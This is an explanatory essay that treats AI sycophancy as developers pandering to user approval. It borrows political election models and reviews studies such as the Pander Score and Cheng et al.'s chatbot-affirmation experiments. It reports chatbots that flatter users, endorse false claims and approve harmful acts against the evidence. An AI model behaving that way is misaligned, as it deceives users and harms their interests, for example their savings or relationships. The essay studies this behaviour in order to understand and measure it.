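# Pandering to user approval as a market pressure on AI model behavior

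## What pandering means and what AI developers measure

Pandering means choosing what an audience approves of when one's own information suggests that something else would serve it better. Political economists use the word for elected leaders who follow public opinion when they have reason to think it mistaken. Companies that build AI chatbots face a similar temptation because they rely partly on users' responses to train their models and to choose which versions to release.

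Suppose a user plans to leave a salaried job to start a business delivering fresh lunches to offices, and she asks a chatbot to assess her plan. The plan is weak because the price of a lunch doesn't cover the ingredients and the courier, and because she assumes that most first-time customers will order every week. The chatbot could answer candidly, working through a month of losses and suggesting a trial with twenty customers before she gives notice. Or it could encourage her by calling the concept strong and offering to write the launch announcement. Suppose also that she would rate the encouraging answer higher.

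Her rating is a form of approval, which covers any sign that users like an answer or a product, such as a rating, a vote for one answer over another, continued use or a renewed subscription. User welfare is how well the answer serves her interests, counting consequences such as the effect on her savings. A developer panders when it can tell that the candid answer is better for her but still ships a model that gives the encouraging one because users prefer it. Sycophancy is the corresponding trait in the model, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it.

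If the price instead covered the costs and forty offices had already signed up, "this is a strong plan" would be warranted agreement rather than sycophancy. Warranted agreement is agreement with a claim or choice that is sound.

The type of pandering also depends on why she prefers the encouraging answer. She may want the truth but wrongly believe the plan is sound, so the candid answer looks to her like poor analysis. A developer that caters to this mistaken belief engages in informational pandering. If she enjoys praise regardless of the plan's quality, a developer that caters to that enjoyment engages in taste-based pandering. Better evidence could correct her belief but might do little to change her taste for praise.

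### Why agreement proves nothing by itself

Counting how often a chatbot agrees with its users does not distinguish pandering from justified agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore uses an AI grader that first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. The grader then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as the opposite error. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples, which is good agreement, but those researchers also designed the test.

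*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes adopting a user's position from overrating the user or their work, and finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the work. For example, a chatbot could correct every figure in the lunch plan and still call the plan brilliant.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a model's agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. Pandering likewise requires going against better information, so a chatbot that never spots the pricing error is simply wrong when it approves the plan. It comes much closer to pandering if it points out the error to a neutral questioner but not to the plan's owner.

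Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the behavior as sycophantic, although the word describes an attempt to win human approval. They found five common ways of measuring sycophancy. Researchers give the chatbot a description of the user and check whether its answers change, ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, plant misleading keywords in a question, pair an image with a false statement, or have a second model grade the responses. Some of these tests may detect behavior other than sycophancy. A chatbot that answers a doctoral student differently from a schoolchild may just be adapting to its reader, and one that abandons a correct answer under questioning may be unstable in general. Batzner and colleagues would call such results "agreeableness bias" or "response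 alignment" unless someone has asked human judges whether the behavior is sycophantic.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's conduct. The researchers used these ratings to develop an eight-item scale with three facets: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement. Chatbots that the researchers had instructed to flatter scored higher on all three. So people can recognize the behavior, at least in someone else's conversation, but the lunch entrepreneur is reading about her own plan. The scale also doesn't check the facts, so supporting a plan raises a chatbot's sycophancy score even when the plan is sound.

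The objection is a good reason to be careful with the word and with comparisons between studies. But users' perception cannot be the only test, because users who believe the flattery will not report it as excessive, and they are the ones it is most likely to harm.

### The Pander Score

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) has a narrower target that can be measured more exactly. It measures whether a model's support for a claim follows the user's apparent stance, after accounting for any new evidence the user has supplied. It covers 18 models from eight developers.

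The procedure starts from 349 claims in seven fields, from nutrition to the paranormal. One claim is that daily social media use raises adolescents' anxiety and depression scores by more than a stated amount. For each claim, two AI models write about 32 realistic messages, some as a believer, some as a skeptic and some as a person with no leaning. The model under test answers each message. Two AI judges then estimate, as probabilities, how strongly the user appears to believe the claim (*v*) and how strongly the response supports it (*c*). To put both on one scale, the judges estimate what a sincere person who wrote each text would pay for a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. The researchers average the judges' estimates and discard cases where the estimates differ by more than 0.2.

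For each claim they then fit a line:

logit(*c*) = α + β · logit(*v*) + error

Here logit(*p*) is the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is one half. The intercept α therefore measures how much support the model expresses to a user with no apparent leaning, and the slope β measures how much that support changes with the user's leaning. The Pander Score is the average slope over all claims, weighted by the number of usable messages and multiplied by 100. A model that expresses 50% confidence to a neutral user would express about 61% to a user who seems 90% sure if its score were 20, and about 82% if its score were 70.

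A model should change its answer when a user offers real evidence, so Botas and colleagues try to keep evidence out of their test messages. They choose claims on which users are unlikely to know anything the model does not, instruct the message writers to add no evidence, and drop any message in which either of two judges finds some. Human ratings give little support to this last filter. In a check of 77 messages, it flagged one and the human raters flagged five others. The exclusion of evidence therefore depends mostly on how the messages were written.

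Botas and colleagues ran the test on conversational messages, in which the user wants an answer to a question, and on instructional ones, in which the user assigns a task. These are the scores for six developers' flagship models as of August 2026:

| Model | Conversational | Instructional |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
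| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

Claude Fable 5's conversational score is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All 18 models scored higher on instructions than in conversation. A person who wants talking points for one side of a debate does not need a correction, so the instructional score covers only messages for which two judges were at least 90% certain that the truth of the claim mattered. In one example, a user asked for a sign that contained an overstated health figure. Grok 4.6 repeated and endorsed the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign and corrected the number. The lunch entrepreneur may likewise be at more risk when she asks for a letter to investors than when she asks for a verdict.

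The ranking of models is more reliable than the size of their scores. Using one judge alone instead of the other raised every model's instructional score by 6 to 34 points but did not change the order, apart from statistical ties. The test covers only single exchanges in English, and a model too rigid to respond to good evidence could still do well on it. It measures support for claims but not praise. Botas and colleagues use "pandering" as shorthand for the model's behavior, and their score does not measure whether a developer's pursuit of approval caused that behavior.

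### How approval reaches a developer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

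Much of the information about what people like comes from preference data, which records which of two or more answers a person judged better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets that gather these judgments in different ways. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users on an open website, usually between answers from two different models. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four answers. A crowdworker who imagines being the lunch entrepreneur has no savings at stake and will never learn how the business went.

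Training involves far more responses than people could read, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the votes. It assigns each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Developers fit the scores to the recorded votes and then use them in place of human judges during reinforcement learning. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A simple vote doesn't record the reason for the choice. If the entrepreneur picks the encouraging answer, the record is the same whether she liked the praise, the clear layout or what she took to be sound analysis.

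Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let the person who asked a question rate a single answer, usually within moments of reading it. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings from ChatGPT to training as a separate reward signal.

Developers also consider user approval when deciding what to release. OpenAI first tests a new version's abilities and safety and has experienced staff try it. The company then runs an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side and their patterns of use. User approval can therefore favor an encouraging style twice, first when votes shape the model and again when the company chooses between finished versions.

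Other signals take longer to arrive. Engagement is how much people use a product, and retention is whether they come back to it or keep paying. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives less weight to time spent in the product than to whether users did what they came to do, but the company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, gave all 100 points to long-term retention when a podcast interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), asked him to divide them among his measures of success. He reasoned that people who still come back after three months must be getting their problems solved. Three months leaves more time for bad advice to show than a thumbs-up does. But the entrepreneur might still be waiting for her first accounts by then, and she may keep using the chatbot for recipes and tax questions whatever it told her about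 the plan.

Business customers express approval through contracts. In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), OpenAI's Sarah Friar observes that the market long judged software by seats purchased, active users and licenses renewed. She proposes counting completed work instead, such as customer issues resolved or code changes that pass their tests. That would bring the measure closer to user welfare, at least for tasks with a clear finish. Investors still see spending. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of September 2026. This means that customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend roughly $900 as a group, including those who cut back or left. Such growth reflects both satisfaction with existing uses and the discovery of new ones.

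In the terms of the election models, users are the voters, the developer is the leader, the model's behavior is the policy, and continued use is re-election. That behavior includes what the model tells the entrepreneur, how warmly it speaks to her, and which requests it refuses, wholly or in part. A leader may have some insulation, an arrangement that keeps a decision from depending on short-run approval, as life tenure does for a judge. Without insulation, whether a leader panders depends heavily on the chance of discovery, the probability that voters or users learn whether a choice was right before they next choose whom to keep. For the entrepreneur, that is the chance that she learns she is losing money on each lunch before her subscription comes up for renewal.

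## How pandering arises in elections and where the model fits AI developers

*Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) gives the standard account of electoral pandering. Snyder (2011) retells one of its cases, that of Earl Warren, a governor of California who later became Chief Justice of the United States. In 1950, at the height of the McCarthy era, Warren faced a difficult reelection campaign and proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear that they did not belong to the Communist Party. Seven months earlier, he had denounced a move to impose loyalty oaths on University of California faculty. His later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably be ineffective, but opinion polls showed that a frightened public favored it.

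Canes-Wrone and colleagues show that pandering like Warren's can arise even when the leader has nerve and the voters are not afraid. In their model, voters want whatever policy works and would keep a leader they knew to be able. But they cannot observe ability, so they infer it from the leader's choices, and that can be enough to make a leader act against his own evidence.

### When voters doubt a leader's ability

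In this example, a governor must choose between raising a river wall, which most voters favor, and paying to move houses off the flood plain. Its structure follows Canes-Wrone and colleagues, but the river and the numbers are illustrative.

Voters think there is a 0.7 probability that the wall is the right policy. They think the governor is as likely to be competent as not, and he knows whether he is. A competent governor knows the right policy, while a less competent one has only an engineers' report, which is right 80% of the time whichever policy is better. Voters see which policy he chooses, and a major flood before the election would show them whether he chose well. The probability of such a flood, *d*, is therefore the chance of discovery. Voters then choose between him and a challenger who is competent with probability 0.5, and they want the more competent of the two because the winner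 will make the next decision. The governor cares first about staying in office, and he picks the better policy if both give him the same chance of reelection.

Suppose he is less competent and the report favors moving the houses. Combining the report with the starting belief gives the probability that the report is right:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Moving the houses is therefore the better bet, and a governor who thought only of the public would do it.

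How voters judge that choice depends on how they expect governors to behave. If every governor followed his evidence, competent ones would choose the wall 70% of the time. Less competent ones would choose it 62% of the time, because faulty reports sometimes lead them to reject a policy that is usually right. If no flood came, voters would put the probability that the governor is competent at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62), or about 0.53, after he built the wall, and at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38), or about 0.44, after he moved the houses. The probability for the challenger is 0.50, so voters would keep the governor who built the wall and replace the one who moved the houses, even though they would welcome the move if they knew it was right.

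If a flood came, voters would judge the governor by whether his choice was right instead of relying on these guesses. If it was right, they would raise their estimate of the probability that he is competent to 0.56, which is enough to keep him in office. If it was wrong, they would vote him out, since a competent governor never chooses wrongly.

If the less competent governor moves the houses, he stays in office only if a flood comes and he turns out to be right, which has probability 0.63*d*. If he builds the wall, he stays if no flood comes, or if one comes and the wall was the right choice, which has probability (1 − *d*) + 0.37*d*. Following the report gives him better odds of staying in office only if *d* exceeds about 0.79. More generally, *d* must exceed 1/(2*r*), where *r* is the probability that the unpopular policy is right given what he knows.

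Below 0.79, then, less competent governors have a reason to build the wall against the report's advice. But if they always did so, only competent governors would move houses, voters would take that unpopular choice as proof of competence, and moving houses would become the best way to keep office. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing course alone, the less competent governor builds the wall about 21% of the time when the report recommends moving houses. That raises his overall rate of choosing the wall to 70%, the same as a competent governor's, so voters can't judge competence from the choice alone. Voters who haven't seen an outcome are then indifferent between the incumbent and the challenger, and they reelect wall builders somewhat more often. That advantage, 26 percentage points when *d* is 0.5, is just large enough to make the less competent governor indifferent between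 following a contrary report and ignoring it. Competent governors still act on what they know, because any flood would prove them right.

Pandering does little damage in this example, reducing how often governors choose correctly from 90% to about 89%. The loss would differ with other numbers, but a strong incentive to pander need not produce much pandering.

Pandering also requires a close race. If the challenger's probability of competence were below 0.44, voters would prefer a governor with an untested record, so building the wall against his evidence would gain him nothing. If it were above 0.53, no untested record would be good enough. The governor's only hope would be a visible success, and following the report gives him the better chance of one.

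Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* reports that they found presidents were most willing to take unpopular positions when their approval ratings were well above or well below average. The model predicts this for leaders who are safe or nearly beaten. The finding is weaker evidence about pandering itself, because a president may also believe in a proposal that follows public opinion.

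### When better information makes things worse

In the example, voters keep a leader who makes the popular choice unless events prove him wrong, but keep one who makes the unpopular choice only if events prove him right. Ashworth and Shotts (2010), in *Does Informative Media Commentary Reduce Politicians' Incentives to Pander?*, call this an asymmetric burden of proof and use it to study what happens when the press comments on a leader's choices. Accurate commentary usually reduces pandering because, like the flood, it shows voters whether the leader was right. But even unbiased commentators make mistakes, and a leader considering a sound but unpopular policy may fear that they will wrongly condemn it, which makes the popular policy look safer. Snyder explains that a press that criticizes only on overwhelming evidence can sometimes give better results, because the leader can choose the unpopular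 policy without worrying about a mistaken attack.

*Agency Problems in Political Science* (Devdariani 2022) extends the 2001 model to voters who choose whether to spend effort learning how a policy turned out. This work later appeared in a journal as *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Devdariani and Hirsch 2023). When learning the outcome takes moderate effort, voters generally investigate unpopular policies more than popular ones. Their attention can make leaders more truthful by raising the reward for a sound unpopular choice, but it can also make them less truthful. A leader who is ahead may choose the popular policy to avoid scrutiny, and one who is behind may choose a policy that attracts scrutiny, in the hope that a visible success will win him the election.

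### Defying opinion to look able

Leaders can also make the opposite error and choose an unpopular policy when their own evidence favors the popular one. Canes-Wrone and colleagues call this fake leadership. It can happen only if voters learn more about the results of one policy than of the other.

Suppose the challenger in the river example is competent with probability 0.54. The governor will now lose the election whichever policy he chooses, unless voters see it succeed. His report favors the wall, so the probability that moving the houses is right is only about 0.10. If voters are equally likely to notice either success, he should build the wall. But if nobody notices a wall that works, while a rescued neighborhood makes the news, he may gamble on moving the houses. With these numbers, moving the houses gives him a better chance of winning only if voters are more than nine times as likely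 to learn its result as the result of building the wall.

Devdariani finds that voters' choice of what to investigate can cause or worsen pandering, but it can never cause or worsen fake leadership. For fake leadership to arise, something else, such as how newspapers pick their stories, would have to make the results unequally visible by enough to outweigh the effect of voters' attention.

A less able politician can also act just to avoid seeming idle. *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation* (Gibbs and Shaver, 2026) models a politician with two periods before an election. In each period, an able politician may develop a workable policy, and a workable policy may visibly succeed. A less able politician never develops a workable policy, but he can enact a bad one and ask voters to be patient, because they cannot tell it from a good policy that is slow to show results.

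If both chances are one half and politicians gain only reputation from acting, the less able politician enacts a bad policy half the time. If a workable policy's chance of visible success rises to 0.8, he does so only about 22% of the time, because a lack of results now hurts his reputation more. Better discovery therefore discourages needless action as well as needless caution.

### When voters doubt a leader's aims

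Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, build their model around the worry that a leader may know what is best and still not want it. The model has two periods with one decision in each. Every official knows the right option, but voters know only that the popular option is right with probability *p*, which is more than one half. A share *c* of officials want what voters would want if fully informed, and the rest want the opposite. Voters can't tell the two groups apart.

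Officials have two motives. The legacy motive is the satisfaction, worth *G*, of personally making the decision they prefer. The office motive is the value *R* of holding office for its own sake, including its prestige and perks. An official who stays for another period gets *G* + *R*, because she also makes the next decision as she likes. If she values the next period at a fraction β of the present one and voters learn nothing about results before the election, she panders when

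β(*G* + *R*) > *G*

The condition is easy to meet. If β is 0.9, office only has to be worth more than a ninth of the legacy. A good official may also think she should pander now so that she can decide well later.

Unlike in the river example, every official in this case panders by picking the popular option whatever she knows. Voters therefore learn nothing about her aims and have no particular reason to keep or dismiss her. In principle, officials could also all pick the unpopular option, but Maskin and Tirole reject that outcome because it would not last once a few officials cared little about staying in office. If the condition fails, nobody panders. Voters then keep officials who made the popular choice, since officials who share the voters' aims are more likely to make it.

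### Referendums, politicians and judges

Maskin and Tirole use the model to compare decisions made directly by voters, by an elected politician, and by an official who never faces reelection. They call the unelected official a judge, though the argument also covers many appointed administrators. The table uses their formulas to show the expected number of right decisions out of two when the popular option is right with probability 0.7.

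| Who decides | 80% of officials share voters' aims | 60% share them |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Judge | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Politician who panders | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Politician who does not pander | 1.66 | 1.30 |

A politician who panders makes the same first decision as a referendum and the same second decision as a judge, so her score is always the average of theirs and she is never the best choice. Appointing a judge is better if officials are mostly trustworthy, and letting voters decide is better if they are not. A politician who does not pander scores higher than the judge in both columns because elections remove some officials with the wrong aims. She still scores lower than a referendum when too few officials share the voters' aims.

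Another reason to assign technical questions to judges is that finding the right answer takes money and effort. An official who will follow public opinion anyway has little reason to investigate and would rather pay for polls. An official who can ignore opinion will investigate when the legacy she expects from correcting a popular mistake outweighs the money and effort. Momentous decisions are better assigned to politicians, because a large enough legacy outweighs the wish to stay in office. Maskin and Tirole would also give judges narrower powers than politicians, since voters can't use what they learn from a judge's decisions to replace her.

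Pandering also depends on how likely voters are to discover whether a decision was right. Suppose an official values another period in office twice as much as making her preferred decision now. If voters have more than a one-in-four chance of learning the outcome before the election, officials can no longer all pander in equilibrium. Above one in two, there is an equilibrium in which every official makes the right first decision, including those who would rather not, because they want the approval of voters who may soon learn the outcome. This finding depends partly on the model's short horizon. Maskin and Tirole note that with successive generations of officials, some of those with the wrong aims would keep choosing badly.

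The comparison changes when a decision could harm a minority. Suppose the majority knows which option it prefers, and the only doubt is whether that option would do the minority serious harm. In a referendum, the majority's preference wins regardless of the harm. A judge may weigh the harm, though she may also favor a small group unduly, and an elected politician falls in between.

For example, suppose a measure brings society a gain of 1 if the majority should prevail and a loss of 3 if it should not. Suppose also that 40% of officials side with the majority, 20% side with the minority and 40% weigh both fairly, and that none of them pander. A judge is the best choice when the probability that the majority should prevail is 0.5, a politician when it is 0.9 and a referendum when it is 0.99. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the U.S. Constitution follows a similar logic in leaving ordinary policy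 to elected officials and threats to guaranteed rights to federal judges. If politicians pander, they are no longer the best choice at intermediate probabilities, and the choice is again between judges and a referendum.

Morelli and Van Weelden show in *Ideology and Information in Policymaking* that politicians have more reason to pander on divisive issues, because voters can learn more about a politician's aims from her position on them. A larger minority makes an issue more divisive, so policy can favor the majority more as the minority grows.

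Some evidence suggests that facing reelection changes what officials do. Maskin and Tirole cite research by Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found more employment discrimination charges in U.S. states where judges face reelection. They also cite Besley and Stephen Coate, who found lower retail electricity prices in states that elect their utility regulators. These studies show that officials respond to voters, but they don't establish pandering. Low electricity prices could mean that elected regulators protect consumers well, or that they put off repairs to the grid.

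### How well the models fit AI developers

A developer resembles the leader in both models. It knows more than its users about how its chatbot behaves, it benefits when they stay, and they often have to decide whether to stay before they can judge its work. But while a governor deciding on a river wall knows something about that particular river, a developer chooses a chatbot's general tendencies without seeing the lunch entrepreneur's plan. So the information that matters for pandering is what the developer knows about those tendencies, such as a test showing that a more agreeable version gives worse business advice.

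A developer without such a test may be ignorant, but its ignorance could come from pursuing approval. Ratings are cheap and constantly available, while finding out what happened to people who took a chatbot's advice is slow and expensive. By Maskin and Tirole's reasoning, a developer that plans to follow the ratings anyway has little reason to pay for that research.

Users have more incentive than voters to check what they are choosing. A single vote almost never changes who governs, so voters have little reason to study the candidates. The entrepreneur gets the chatbot she chooses and bears the losses if its advice is bad. But voters across a state can all learn about their governor from the same flood, while she alone learns from the failure of her lunch business, and only about one conversation. She usually sees only her own conversations, whereas the developer can compare millions.

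Because users choose individually, a developer also gains and loses them one by one, whereas a governor wins or loses everything at once. A governor therefore has little reason to pander when the race is lopsided. Even a dominant developer has some users who are close to leaving, so it is never quite as secure as a governor who is far ahead, but each departure does it little harm. The likely result is steady pressure on everyday answers, with fewer of the dramatic reversals that an election can produce.

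Users can also consult the incumbent and the challenger at the same time. If the entrepreneur shows her plan to two chatbots and only one objects to the price of the lunches, she is warned before spending anything. Voters rarely get such a warning. It helps only if she investigates the disagreement rather than keeping whichever chatbot endorsed the plan. Competition also doesn't always push toward the popular answer. In *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024), two competing politicians can each exaggerate what they privately know.

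The biggest difference is that a chatbot can adapt its answer to each user. A governor must choose one policy for everyone, so pleasing the wall's supporters means disappointing its opponents. Maskin and Tirole suggest that elected officials may find it hard to pander to several audiences at once, such as when they must sound tough at home and credible in arms talks abroad. A chatbot can give a believer and a skeptic opposite answers, as Botas and colleagues' Pander Score shows, and neither sees what the other was told.

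Hu (2020), in *Electoral Accountability and Selection with Personalized Information Aggregation*, studies voters who each receive information tailored to them. Voters with extreme views get information biased toward their own party, which makes it harder to tell good performance from bad. Disagreement between the two sides can reduce this effect, because it makes centrist voters with unbiased information more likely to decide the election. Chatbot users have no such safeguard, because each user alone decides whether to keep their subscription.

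The concern about minorities also applies when developers average ratings across users, because a thumbs-up counts the same however much is at stake. An encouraging style might please a million people slightly and lead a thousand to lose their savings. It would still get the better average rating, much as a measure that helps most voters a little and hurts a few badly would win a referendum.

### Why discouraging advice is hard to prove right

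The river example assumes that a flood is equally likely to test either policy, but with advice, one recommendation is often more likely to be tested than the other. If a chatbot encourages the entrepreneur and she opens the business, she will eventually learn from her accounts whether the plan was sound. If it talks her out of the plan, she knows she gave up something she wanted but may never find out whether the business would have failed.

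The same arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *d*₁ be the chance of discovery after the popular choice and *d*₂ the chance after the unpopular one. With the earlier numbers, the less competent leader follows a contrary report consistently only if

0.63 × (*d*₁ + *d*₂) > 1

The two chances must therefore add up to more than about 1.58. If nobody learns what would have happened after discouraging advice, *d*₂ is zero and the sum cannot exceed 1, so some pandering survives even if every failure of encouraging advice is discovered. A developer could ease the problem by having its chatbot recommend a small test, such as a trial with twenty customers, because a test produces evidence whether the advice was encouraging or not.

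Results are also hard to interpret. The lunch business might fail because the plan was bad or because a large office nearby closed. Devdariani studies voters who see how well off they are but can't separate the effects of a policy from those of an outside shock, such as a currency crisis. A politician in this model is tempted to pander only when he foresees a medium-sized shock. A large shock, good or bad, will decide the election whatever he does, and if the shock is small, a policy that works is his best way to win. When he foresees a medium-sized shock, he chooses the popular policy as a desperate gamble if the shock is bad, or as insurance in case his own information is wrong if it is good. This strategy has no close parallel for AI developers, because they can't foresee what will happen to each user's business. But users can misread results as voters do. The entrepreneur may blame the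 office closure for a loss that the price of her lunches would have caused anyway.

Timing makes bad advice even harder to discover, since a governor may have years to show results while a subscriber may decide each month whether to renew. The election models show that how often users discover bad advice matters a great deal, but the actual rate has to be measured.

### Mistaken beliefs and the enjoyment of agreement

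Both election models describe informational pandering. If voters knew everything the leader knew, they would want him to defy their opinion.

Neither model covers taste-based pandering. Maskin and Tirole come close at the end of their paper, where they remark that people often choose newspapers and television networks that confirm their prejudices, and that the media pander to them much as politicians do. Even this example is ambiguous, because a reader may enjoy having her views confirmed, or she may think the newspaper she agrees with is more accurate.

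Pleasure is a real benefit, so satisfying users' taste for agreement is not always pandering. If a home cook wants to hear that dinner looks delicious, a little exaggeration may do no harm. Flattery becomes pandering when the developer has reason to think that users lose more from it than they gain from enjoying it.

The two motives can reinforce each other. Suppose the entrepreneur would pay $20 for the pleasure of hearing praise, and a candid answer would save her $10,000 if her plan is unsound. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that it is unsound, candor is worth about $100 to her and she should prefer it. If she thinks the chance is only 0.1%, candor is worth about $10 and she will choose the praise. Her mistaken belief makes her underestimate what she could lose by choosing flattery, so even a mild taste for it is enough to sway her. A taste for agreement should therefore matter most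 where users think little is at stake, or where someone else would bear the loss.

The two kinds of pandering also differ in how users may respond when they discover them. A user who wanted sound advice has a reason to leave once she learns that the chatbot misled her, while one who wanted praise may learn the same thing and keep using it.

Suppose that in the river example, voters enjoy agreement so much that they keep a governor even after a flood proves his popular wall a mistake, but still dismiss one who wrongly moved the houses. A less competent governor would then build the wall every time, because he could never lose his job for it. Making mistakes more likely to be discovered would no longer help, because voters would punish only the unpopular ones. Few users are likely to be this forgiving of wrong advice about their savings, but many may be when the subject is a poem or an argument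 with a friend.

Researchers can separate the motives by correcting the belief first. They could show the entrepreneur that each lunch loses money, make sure she accepts the calculation, and then ask which original answer she would rather have received. If she now picks the candid one, her earlier preference rested on a mistake about the plan, whereas still picking the encouraging one means she values something in it besides its accuracy.

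## Whether users prefer answers that flatter them

A developer gains from pandering only if users reward it. The lunch entrepreneur example assumed that she would rate the encouraging answer higher. Researchers have begun to test this by letting people talk to chatbots that agree with them to different degrees, and the results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side and were more eager to use it again. In another, people found a chatbot that flattered them more than usual slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Much of the conflict arises because the teams compared the agreeable chatbot with different alternatives.

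### How much agreement chatbots already offer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots approve of what their users do. They gave 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini, three kinds of text: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents.

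The models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum posts. One writer had left bags of trash hanging on a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up commendable. On average, the models approved of the harmful acts 47% of the time, ranging from about 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model. Each advice request came with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist, which allowed a direct comparison between the models and people.

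Cheng and colleagues sum up by saying that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and news reports disagree about what this means. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes models as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user. The Decoder correctly describes the gap in percentage points above a human rate of 39%. An earlier version of the paper under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the counts. Among replies that took a clear position on the advice requests, people approved 39.1% of the time and the models between 77.2% and 94.3%, averaging 87.4%. The gap is 48 percentage points, and models were more than twice as likely as people to approve. A rate 49% higher than the human one would be only about 58%, well below that of the least approving model. The 49 figure is probably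 an average of the results for the three kinds of text, which were 48, 51 and 47.

These rates exclude replies that were neutral or approved only by implication, which made up 69% of the human replies and 57% to 86% of each model's. When Cheng and colleagues counted explicit approval as a share of all replies, most models still approved more often than people, but the Qwen model and the smaller of two Mistral models did not. Some of the approval was presumably warranted, since people who ask for advice sometimes have sound plans. The forum posts are a better test of sycophancy, though the human approval rate there is zero only because Cheng and colleagues selected posts that readers had condemned. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the Pander Scores of newer models vary widely between developers.

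### Taking sides in a personal conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. In one, a man tells his family about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong, then wrote a message to the other person. In the last experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

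The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were among people whose chatbot took their side.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

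The effects on judgment were less than half as large when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about what had happened. The effects on approval were no smaller. So people may like being told they are right even when it does less to change their minds.

The remaining experiment gave 801 people the same kind of imagined dispute but told some of them that another person had written the reply. As before, replies that took people's side made them feel 43% more in the right and 21% less willing to make amends. People rated a reply more highly if they thought a human had written it, but the supposed author made no significant difference to how far it swayed them. In messages to the other party in the dispute, about 75% of those whose reply had faulted them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose reply had taken their side.

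How these results apply to the market is less clear. The 13% is a difference in average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, to a question about future use. It does not mean that 13% more people would come back, and nobody in the experiments had to choose a chatbot or pay for one.

The disagreeing chatbot was instructed to find the user's conduct unacceptable whatever the user described, so it was not simply candid. Cheng and colleagues had deliberately looked for ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a case, so the chatbot probably condemned some users who had done nothing wrong and had good reason to rate it lower. The agreeable chatbot was close to an ordinary product. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, both approved of users at rates similar to the agreeable chatbot's. The experiment therefore shows that people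 prefer something like an ordinary chatbot to one that always takes the other side, but not that a developer could win users by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering.

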